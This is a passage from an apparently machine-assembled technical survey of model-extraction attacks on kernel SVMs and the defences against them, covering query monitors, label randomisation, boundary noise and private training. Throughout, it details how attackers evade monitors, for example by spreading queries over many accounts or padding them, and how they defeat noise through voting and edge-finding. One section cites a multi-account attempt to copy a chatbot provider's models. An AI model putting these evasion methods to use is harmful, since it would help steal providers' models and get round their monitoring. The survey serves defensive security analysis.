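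An intermediate threshold gave false alarms on 0.6% of 50-query blocks. Each simulated customer sent 120 blocks, so this averaged about 0.7 false alarms per customer.

PRADA needs only the inputs and their labels, so an owner could run it unchanged on a kernel SVM, but it would often start too late. The label-only attack on the circle victim would be almost over by the time PRADA began testing, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues' 48-query copy of the Adult model would already be finished.

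Some longer attacks would also look like honest traffic. Juuti and colleagues used uniformly random images as one example of honest traffic, and these caused no false alarms from PRADA on the digit classifier. But uniform queries are also the simplest way to retrain a copy or collect equations. When Juuti and colleagues tested PRADA against a line-search attack by Tramèr and colleagues, the first 5,000 queries were random, and PRADA raised no alarm until the attacker had begun the line searches.

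Conversely, honest customers of a kernel SVM may look suspicious if the inputs are yes-or-no columns. The distance between two such inputs is the square root of the number of columns where they differ, so the distances can take only a few values and need not follow a bell curve.

An attacker who knows about the test can add useless queries that restore the bell curve. Juuti and colleagues estimated that this takes at least 3 to 10 times as many extra queries as the attack uses. They found such queries hard to construct, and adding random noise to images did not work. Opening more accounts is easier, because PRADA never starts testing an account that sends at most 100 queries. The average RBF attack of 2,050 queries needs only 21 such accounts.

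### Estimating what customers have learned

*Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2017) proposed a monitor, designed and tested for decision trees, that estimates how much of the model a customer could rebuild. One version trains its own tree on all of a customer's queries and the answers returned. It then measures the tree's information gain, which is how much the tree reduces uncertainty about the classes of a set of validation examples. It divides this by the information gain of the owner's tree to get an "extraction status" in percent.

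A second version measures how much of each class's region a customer's queries cover, and it can also combine accounts. In one test, ten users attacked the same tree. After 1,000 queries each, the status was 28% for one user, 51% for three together and 69% for five. To find the most informed group without trying every combination, the monitor adds one user at a time, each time choosing the one who raises the status most.

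Kesarwani and colleagues reported no false-alarm rate. Juuti and colleagues suspected it might be high, because an honest customer's queries can also cover a large part of the input space.

The same problem would arise with a kernel SVM. The owner could adapt the first version by training an SVM on each customer's queries and measuring its agreement with the victim. But this would underestimate what an attacker could learn by solving equations. Any customer who has received 496 varied exact scores from a quadratic victim with 30 coordinates can recover the model, even if they never try. Extraction status could help an owner set prices or query limits, but it can't show which customers are stealing the model.

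### Attacks through many accounts

By 2026, monitoring research had turned to large groups of accounts. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) cites a report by the AI company Anthropic of an attempt to copy its language models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Khilar's experiments added 50 attacking accounts to real chatbot conversations. Together, these accounts sent about 1,640 queries a week, or about 33 each.

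Monitoring accounts one at a time caught almost nothing. Monitoring for groups of accounts moving towards the same topics caught simple attacks in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. When half of the attackers' queries were ordinary conversation, the best version still caught 50% to 96%.

These results are for groups that made up 14% to 50% of the monitored accounts. When the share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no monitor that both caught attacks reliably and kept false alarms low. Attackers who increased their activity slowly also escaped detection more often, because the monitor learned to treat their queries as normal. Honest teams that tested the chatbot from ten accounts set off the alarm about as often as attackers did.

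Khilar also proves a limit that applies to any model. Suppose that in a fraction π of weeks, some honest group sends queries with exactly the same statistical pattern as an attack. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of α can then catch at most a fraction α/π of attacks. If such groups appear in 20% of weeks and the owner accepts a 1% false-alarm rate, the monitor catches at most 5% of attacks.

Kernel SVMs are harder to protect by watching queries than chatbots are, because copying them takes so few queries. At 1,640 queries a week, the average attack on an RBF SVM would take nine days, so a weekly check would run only once or twice during the attack.

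*FlowGuard* (2026) avoids the problem of multiple accounts by evaluating each query separately. It estimates how likely each query would be among legitimate data and blocks the least likely. In tests on intrusion detectors for energy systems, PRADA failed when attackers coordinated several accounts. FDINet, an earlier method designed for such attacks, still worked but had a false-positive rate of 53%. *FlowGuard* kept a high detection rate across attacks that generate their own inputs.

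Such a filter could protect a kernel SVM by blocking uniformly drawn inputs and perhaps many bracketing queries, which often lie between the classes, where real data are rare. It would not stop an attacker whose queries resemble real inputs. In the circle example, real inputs cluster near the origin and near radius √2. The attacker can query six points in those clusters, (0, 0), (±√2, 0), (0, ±√2) and (1, 1), and their exact scores determine the whole model.

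## Randomising the answers

An owner who can't tell attackers from customers can deliberately give some wrong answers. The simplest method flips each label with a fixed probability ρ, regardless of the input. Customers get flipped labels at the same rate, so ρ has to stay well below one half for the service to be worth paying for.

Even so, the flips ruin a naive attack, because after one early wrong answer, bracketing continues in the half of the segment that doesn't contain the boundary. With ρ = 0.2, the first ten answers are all correct only 11% of the time.

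### Voting over repeated queries

The attacker can send each input several times and keep the more frequent label. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that this works for any ρ below one half, and that it takes at most

8/(1 - 2ρ)² · q ln(q/δ)

queries, where q is the number the attack needs without noise and δ is its chance of failing without noise. The proof has three steps:

1. If the attacker sends an input r times, they expect a share 1 - ρ of correct answers. The vote goes wrong only if this share drops to one half or less. By a Chernoff bound, which limits how far an average of independent answers can stray, the chance of that is at most exp(-r(1 - 2ρ)²/8).
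2. The attack takes q votes, so the chance that any of them goes wrong is at most q times as large.
3. Setting r = 8/(1 - 2ρ)² · ln(q/δ) makes this chance equal to δ. The attack itself may also fail with probability δ, so it succeeds with probability at least 1 - 2δ.

With ρ = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, the average RBF attack would need to send each of its 2,050 queries 236 times, or about 484,000 queries in total. At Google's 2016 price, the attack would cost $242 instead of $1.03.

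The bound is higher than necessary, since an exact binomial calculation gives 37 repeats, or about 76,000 queries. The attacker can use even fewer queries by stopping each vote once one label is far enough ahead. With ρ = 0.2, each answer is four times as likely to be right as wrong, so a label that leads by eight votes is wrong about once in 65,000 cases. Reaching that lead takes 13 queries on average. The table applies the same rule to other values of ρ.

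| Labels flipped | Bound | Average when stopping early | Cost when stopping early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 181,000 | 6,300 | $3 |
| 10% | 272,000 | 12,800 | $6 |
| 20% | 484,000 | 27,300 | $14 |
| 40% | 4.4 million | 277,000 | $138 |

So an owner who gives every fifth customer the wrong answer adds about $13 to the cost of stealing the model.

Attacks designed for noise can need fewer queries than voting. Chandrasekaran and colleagues measured this on a linear classifier for handwritten digits with 64 input coordinates. Without noise, they recovered the weight vector to within 10⁻⁴ in 900 queries, using the method from *Efficient Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis* (Alabdulmohsin, Gao and Zhang). With ρ = 0.4, they needed 36,546 queries, which cost $3.65 at Amazon's price, using the noise-tolerant method from *Near-Optimal Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis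 in the Noisy Setting* (Chen, Hassani and Karbasi). The voting bound for the same task is about 1.8 million queries. The noise-tolerant method splits the problem into 63 two-dimensional ones and has to know ρ in advance.

Only part of the 40-fold increase is due to noise, because the two figures come from different methods. Without noise, the noise-tolerant method took about 720 queries to reach an error of 0.01 on the same data. If the number of queries grows with the logarithm of the precision, the method would need about 1,400 to reach an error of 10⁻⁴, and noise would account for a factor of about 25.

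An attacker who retrains a copy may not need to vote. With ρ = 0.2, the correct label is still more likely at every input, so an SVM with a moderate penalty C can learn the victim's boundary from noisy labels if it has enough of them. The very high C that suits clean labels would make the copy reproduce the flipped labels.

### Giving each input a permanent answer

Taking a majority vote over repeated queries fails if the same input always gets the same answer. *BDPL* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2019) stores its first noisy answer to a query and returns it whenever the input comes back. *ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026), a defence for neural networks, needs no storage because it derives the random choice from the input and a fixed secret seed. In both defences, the random choice must not depend on the account, or the attacker could take the vote across several accounts.

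But the attacker can still take a majority vote over nearly identical inputs. If they change u from 0.5 to 0.500001, the service treats this as a new input and decides again whether to flip the label, but the true label is almost certainly unchanged. The vote can mislead only where the boundary passes between these inputs. If the score doesn't depend on some coordinate, as with w for the cylinder victim, the attacker can vary that coordinate freely and vote even right next to the boundary.

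The owner could respond by rounding each input to two decimals before choosing whether to flip the answer, so that all inputs that round to the same point get the same answer. However, a disc of radius 0.035 in the plane still contains about 37 rounded points, so voting works everywhere except within about 0.035 of the boundary. With more coordinates, more rounded points fit within the same distance.

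### Noise only near the boundary

Bracketing and adaptive retraining send most of their queries close to the boundary, while many queries from honest users lie far from it. Zheng and colleagues therefore flip labels only in a protected zone, made up of all inputs less than a distance Δ from the boundary.

Inside the zone, the chance of a flip depends on a privacy parameter β (ε in the paper):

½ - √(e^(2β) - 1)/(2 + 2e^β)

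The probability that a randomised answer is flipped is 22% for β = 0.64, 40% for β = 0.08 and 46% for β = 0.01. It approaches 50% as β approaches zero.

Zheng and colleagues call the guarantee boundary differential privacy. Take any two inputs in the zone and suppose that beforehand their true labels are equally likely to be the same or different. Once the attacker has seen both answers, the odds that the labels are the same must lie between e^(-β) and e^β. If the two answers match and the flip probability is p, these odds are

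(p² + (1 - p)²)/(2p(1 - p))

Setting them equal to e^β and solving for p gives the formula above. With β = 0.01, two matching answers raise the probability that the true labels match from 50% to only 50.25%.

The guarantee covers only two answers at a time, so it doesn't support Zheng and colleagues' conclusion that the attacker can't locate the boundary within the zone however many queries they send. When each answer is flipped with probability 46%, a majority vote over the answers to about 770 slightly different inputs on the same side of the boundary is right 97.5% of the time. If all 2,050 inputs of the average RBF attack lay in the zone, the attack would still be possible, but voting with early stopping would take about 2.2 million queries and cost about $1,090, a thousand times the original cost.

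The experiments tested logistic regression and a small neural network, but no kernel SVM. Each model was trained on the Mushroom and Adult data, with inputs scaled between -1 and 1. The attacker sent up to 20,000 line-search queries, and the owner used Δ = 1/8 and β = 0.01. On inputs in the zone, the defence lowered the copy's agreement with the victim by up to 12%. It lowered agreement there by 5 to 7 percentage points more than flipping labels everywhere at a rate that gave the same overall agreement.

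The width of the zone mattered more than the amount of noise. Widening it from 1/64 to 1/8 reduced agreement by up to 12%, while lowering β from 0.64 to 0.01 reduced it by at most 4%. Agreement also stopped rising after 5,000 to 20,000 queries, which Zheng and colleagues take as evidence of an upper limit. That limit may apply only to line search, which treats every label as correct.

In three of the four combinations, over 80% of answers were correct after 20,000 queries, but logistic regression on Adult did worse. Since the service flips 46% of labels in the zone, an 80% rate means about 43% of the queries fell there. Zheng and colleagues appear to have measured accuracy on the attack's own queries, so ordinary customers may have received fewer wrong answers. For the circle victim, a zone of 1/8 covers about 10% of the square, but the real inputs near the origin and near radius √2 are all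 outside it.

### Finding the zone around a curved boundary

To decide whether an input is in the zone, Zheng and colleagues move it by Δ up and down along each coordinate and check whether any of these 2d "corner points" has a different label. If one does, the boundary must lie within Δ. The converse holds only if the boundary is flat at this scale and distance is measured as the sum of the changes in all coordinates.

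If the zone is defined by Euclidean distance, the test can miss most of it. Suppose the boundary is flat and meets all 30 coordinate axes at the same angle. Moving an input by Δ along one axis then brings it only Δ/√30, or about 0.18Δ, closer to the boundary. Inputs farther away than that pass the test and get exact labels, so the zone where answers are randomised is less than a fifth as wide as intended.

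Curvature causes another problem for RBF kernels. In the earlier example with γ = 100, the island has a radius of 0.083. If Δ is 1/8, an input 0.1 to the right of the island's centre and 0.1 above it is only 0.06 from the edge, but all four of its corner points miss the island, so it passes the test. Every input inside the island fails the test, so the service returns the correct label for it only 54% of the time. If the island contains the fraudulent transactions the model is meant to catch, the defence makes the service unreliable where customers need it most, and the mistakes are permanent because the service stores its answers.

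The corner test is also slow for a large SVM. For the Adult model with 11,834 support vectors and 122 coordinates, one query would require 244 extra scores, which would take about 2.9 million kernel evaluations.

An owner with an RBF kernel can instead use the score. Moving an input by Δ changes the score by at most

‖w‖ · √(2 - 2exp(-γΔ²))

where ‖w‖ is the length of the SVM's weight vector in feature space, which the owner computes once from the support vectors. Any input whose score is larger than this in absolute value is certainly outside the zone. With γ = 1/30 and Δ = 1/8, the limit is 0.032‖w‖. This test needs no extra scores and never misses an input in the zone, though it will flag some that lie outside it.

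### Recovering the boundary from the edges of the zone

An attacker can also exploit a sharp edge between exact and noisy answers. Suppose the circle victim uses the corner test with Δ = 1/8 and β = 0.01, and the attacker moves from (1.5, 0) towards the origin, sending 20 inputs at each step that differ only far past the decimal point. All 20 answers agree outside the noisy zone, but the chance that they all agree inside it is about four in a million.

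The answers are all +1 above u = 1.125, mixed between 1.125 and 0.875, and all -1 below 0.875. The attacker can find each edge by bracketing it with these groups of 20, which takes at most about 400 queries. The mixed zone is 0.25 wide, so Δ is 0.125. At the outer edge, one corner point must lie exactly on the boundary, and here that point is (1.125 - 0.125, 0), or (1, 0).

Finding one more edge for each of the other four boundary points would complete the system of equations for the circle. The whole attack takes at most about 2,400 queries and costs $1.20. The attack follows from the definition of the corner test, but Zheng and colleagues did not try it. With many coordinates, the attacker would also have to work out which of the 2d corner points touched the boundary. An owner can prevent the attack by making the noise fade gradually with distance.

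### Drawing a new classifier for every query

An older defence has this gradual fading built in. *Adding Robustness to Support Vector Machines Against Adversarial Reverse Engineering* (Alabdulmohsin, Gao and Zhang, 2014) replaces the single linear SVM with a distribution of them. Training uses convex optimisation to choose a mean weight vector and a covariance matrix so that the classifiers vary as much as possible while each stays accurate. For every query, the service draws a new weight vector from this normal distribution and returns the label it gives.

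The drawn classifiers nearly all agree far from the mean boundary and split almost evenly close to it. If the weights vary equally in all directions with standard deviation σ, and inputs have length one, the chance that a label differs from the mean classifier's is 2% at a distance of 2σ, 16% at σ, and nearly 50% at the boundary.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested the defence on 15 datasets from a public repository. They ran active learning attacks against their randomised service, a fixed classifier, and a fixed classifier with independent noise added to its score. According to Chandrasekaran and colleagues, the error in the stolen weight vector was typically about ten times as large with the randomised service as with the other two.

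Chandrasekaran and colleagues confirmed that the defence stops attacks that query near the boundary. Both of their query-generating attacks failed because about half the labels they received were wrong. The voting bound still holds at such inputs, but 1 - 2ρ is so close to zero that voting is impractical. With σ = 0.1, an attacker would need about 60 billion repeats to be 97.5% sure of the label of an input 10⁻⁶ from the boundary.

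However, a copy can still be good when its weights are far from the original's. Suppose the second coordinate is close to zero for all real inputs. The weight vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 45° apart but give almost all of these inputs the same label. The defence spreads its classifiers in directions like this because it can vary the weights there without losing accuracy. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), a review of defences, makes the related criticism that the attacker still collects mostly correct labels because the randomised service stays accurate. When attackers used what they had learned to evade the classifier, the defence lowered their success rate only from 80% to 65% on some datasets.

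Chen, Wang and Zhang (2018) later developed a similar distribution of SVMs in *Randomizing SVM Against Adversarial Attacks Under Uncertainty*, but they used it to defend against evasion rather than copying.

### Averaging the labels of random inputs

Chandrasekaran and colleagues defeated the 2014 defence for linear models by avoiding the boundary. Their attacker draws inputs at random from a sphere of radius one, multiplies each input by its label, +1 or -1, and averages the results. The direction of the average is the estimate of the weight vector.

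This works because every input has a mirror image across the line through the true weight vector, with the same true label and the same chance of a flip. In the average, their parts perpendicular to the weight vector cancel, leaving only the part along it. In two dimensions without noise, the average is 0.64 times the true unit vector. Flipping 20% of labels everywhere reduces this factor to 0.38 but doesn't change the average's direction.

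The proof assumes that the weights vary equally in all directions. The defence by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues learns its covariance from data, so the mirror images may have different chances of a flip and the average may point slightly to one side. The attacker also needs an upper estimate of σ. If the estimate is far too low, the average comes out too short, and the attacker can try again with a higher estimate.

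In the experiments, up to 10⁴ queries were enough for an error of 0.1 in the weight vector, and about 10⁷ for an error of 0.001. At Google's 2016 price, those queries would cost $5 and $5,000. In theory, the number of queries grows with the inverse square of the error, so each further decimal place takes 100 times as many, whereas bracketing needs only three or four more per boundary point. The defence therefore makes exact recovery expensive, but an error of 0.1 is an angle of about 6°, and a copy that far off still agrees with the victim on about 97% of inputs spread evenly in all directions.

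### Carrying both over to an RBF kernel

The 2014 defence randomly draws a finite list of weights, but an RBF SVM has infinitely many in feature space. The SVM's owner could instead draw the m weights αᵢ of the support vectors. A full covariance matrix for the Adult model would contain about 70 million different numbers, so the owner would probably have to restrict it, for instance by varying each weight independently.

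For any kernel, the score is a linear function of the weights. If the weights follow a normal distribution, the score at any input does too, and its average is the mean classifier's score. The more likely label at every input is therefore the mean classifier's label, which helps the attacker. If the service returned the randomised scores themselves, the attacker could average them to estimate the mean classifier's score.

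The averaging attack relies on a symmetry that a curved boundary lacks, but the attacker can count answers instead. Suppose the circle victim draws a new radius for every query, with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.05. The attacker sends 1,000 inputs evenly spaced between (0, 0) and (2, 0). Doubling the fraction of negative answers gives an estimate of the mean radius, with a typical error of 0.008. Repeating this along several segments gives boundary points accurate enough for a decent copy.

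With an RBF kernel, the count can be slightly off. Suppose γ = 1 and an island's weight α is 1.5|b| half the time and 2.5|b| otherwise. The island's average radius is 0.80, but the mean weight of 2|b| gives a radius of 0.83. If the weights are normally distributed, an attacker can avoid this bias by looking for the place where the two labels are equally common, because the mean classifier's score is exactly zero there.

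Retraining on random inputs should work too. As the training set grows, an RBF SVM with suitable settings approaches the best possible classifier for its data, which for these noisy labels is the mean classifier. The noise would hurt adaptive retraining more, because that method selects inputs whose labels are nearly random. The number of queries either method would need is unknown. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested noise only on linear models, so both the defence and the counter-attack are unproven for RBF kernels.

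Learning theory suggests that the location of the noise affects how many queries an attacker needs. Suppose the victim's labels differ from the served ones on a share ν of inputs, and V is the VC dimension. In the worst case, getting within ε of the best possible error rate takes a number of queries at least proportional to Vν²/ε², up to logarithmic factors. For linear classifiers whose labels are flipped at random with a constant probability, the number grows only with log(1/ε). Noise near the boundary can therefore remove the advantage of choosing queries, though the attacker can still learn from many random ones.

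### Private training

Differentially private training also adds randomness, but it protects the training data rather than the model. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) treat attacks on the privacy of the training data as a separate problem in their work on the security of SVMs. A training method is differentially private if adding or removing any one record changes the probability of every possible model by a factor of at most e^β. With β = 0.1, an attacker who thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain patient is in the data can never raise this above 52.5%, even with the complete model.

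The guarantee covers any number of queries, since the owner adds the noise once, during training, and the answers depend on the data only through the finished model. For the same reason, it does nothing to stop copying. As with rounded parameters, an attacker can use exact scores to recover whatever model the owner serves. Private training also favours patterns shared by many records, the same patterns a rival wants to copy.

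An ordinary RBF SVM can't satisfy the definition, because its formula contains training examples. One remedy is to approximate the kernel with a fixed list of random cosine functions of the input, train a linear SVM on their outputs, and add noise to its weights. The resulting formula contains no support vectors.

Approximating the kernel with random cosines can make the model easier to steal. The frequencies of the cosines don't depend on the data, so the owner may well publish them. An attacker who knows them can treat the model as linear and recover a version with 1,000 cosines from 1,001 exact scores, however many support vectors the original had.

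### What protection costs in accuracy

A randomised defence cannot both serve accurate labels and keep them from an attacker who has realistic inputs. Suppose the served answers match the victim's true labels on 95% of real inputs. A copy that agrees with those answers on 99% of real inputs must agree with the victim on at least 94%. The owner can make such a copy less accurate only by serving less accurate answers. Noise near the boundary rarely affects customers because few of them send inputs there, and it rarely affects an attacker who sends the same kind of inputs.

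Ullah and Khojasteh measured this trade-off in 2026 on neural networks that classify images. Their basic defence never changes the top class, but distorts the probabilities of the other classes in the direction that most harms a small stand-in for the attacker's model. On CIFAR-10, the defence reduced the accuracy of a copy trained on 50,000 answers from 81.4% to 51.8% without reducing the victim's accuracy. But a copy trained on the labels alone still reached 81.6%.

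They then also let the defence change the top class of some inputs. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the service's accuracy by 7.9 percentage points and the label-only copy's by about 8.5. On CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, the service lost 6.4 points and the copy about 8.5. With more flips on that set, the service lost more accuracy than the copy. The flips were permanent for each input, so the attacker couldn't remove them by repeating queries.

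A two-class SVM has no other classes whose probabilities the owner could distort. The owner could still change the probability while keeping it on the same side of one half, for instance by returning 0.6 instead of 0.95 for the circle victim at (2, 0). This would make the six equations give wrong answers and would probably spoil any fit meant to recover an RBF model's support vectors, but the attacker could still bracket the circle from its labels with 112 queries. It would also mislead customers who need more than labels, and an owner without such customers might as well return only labels.
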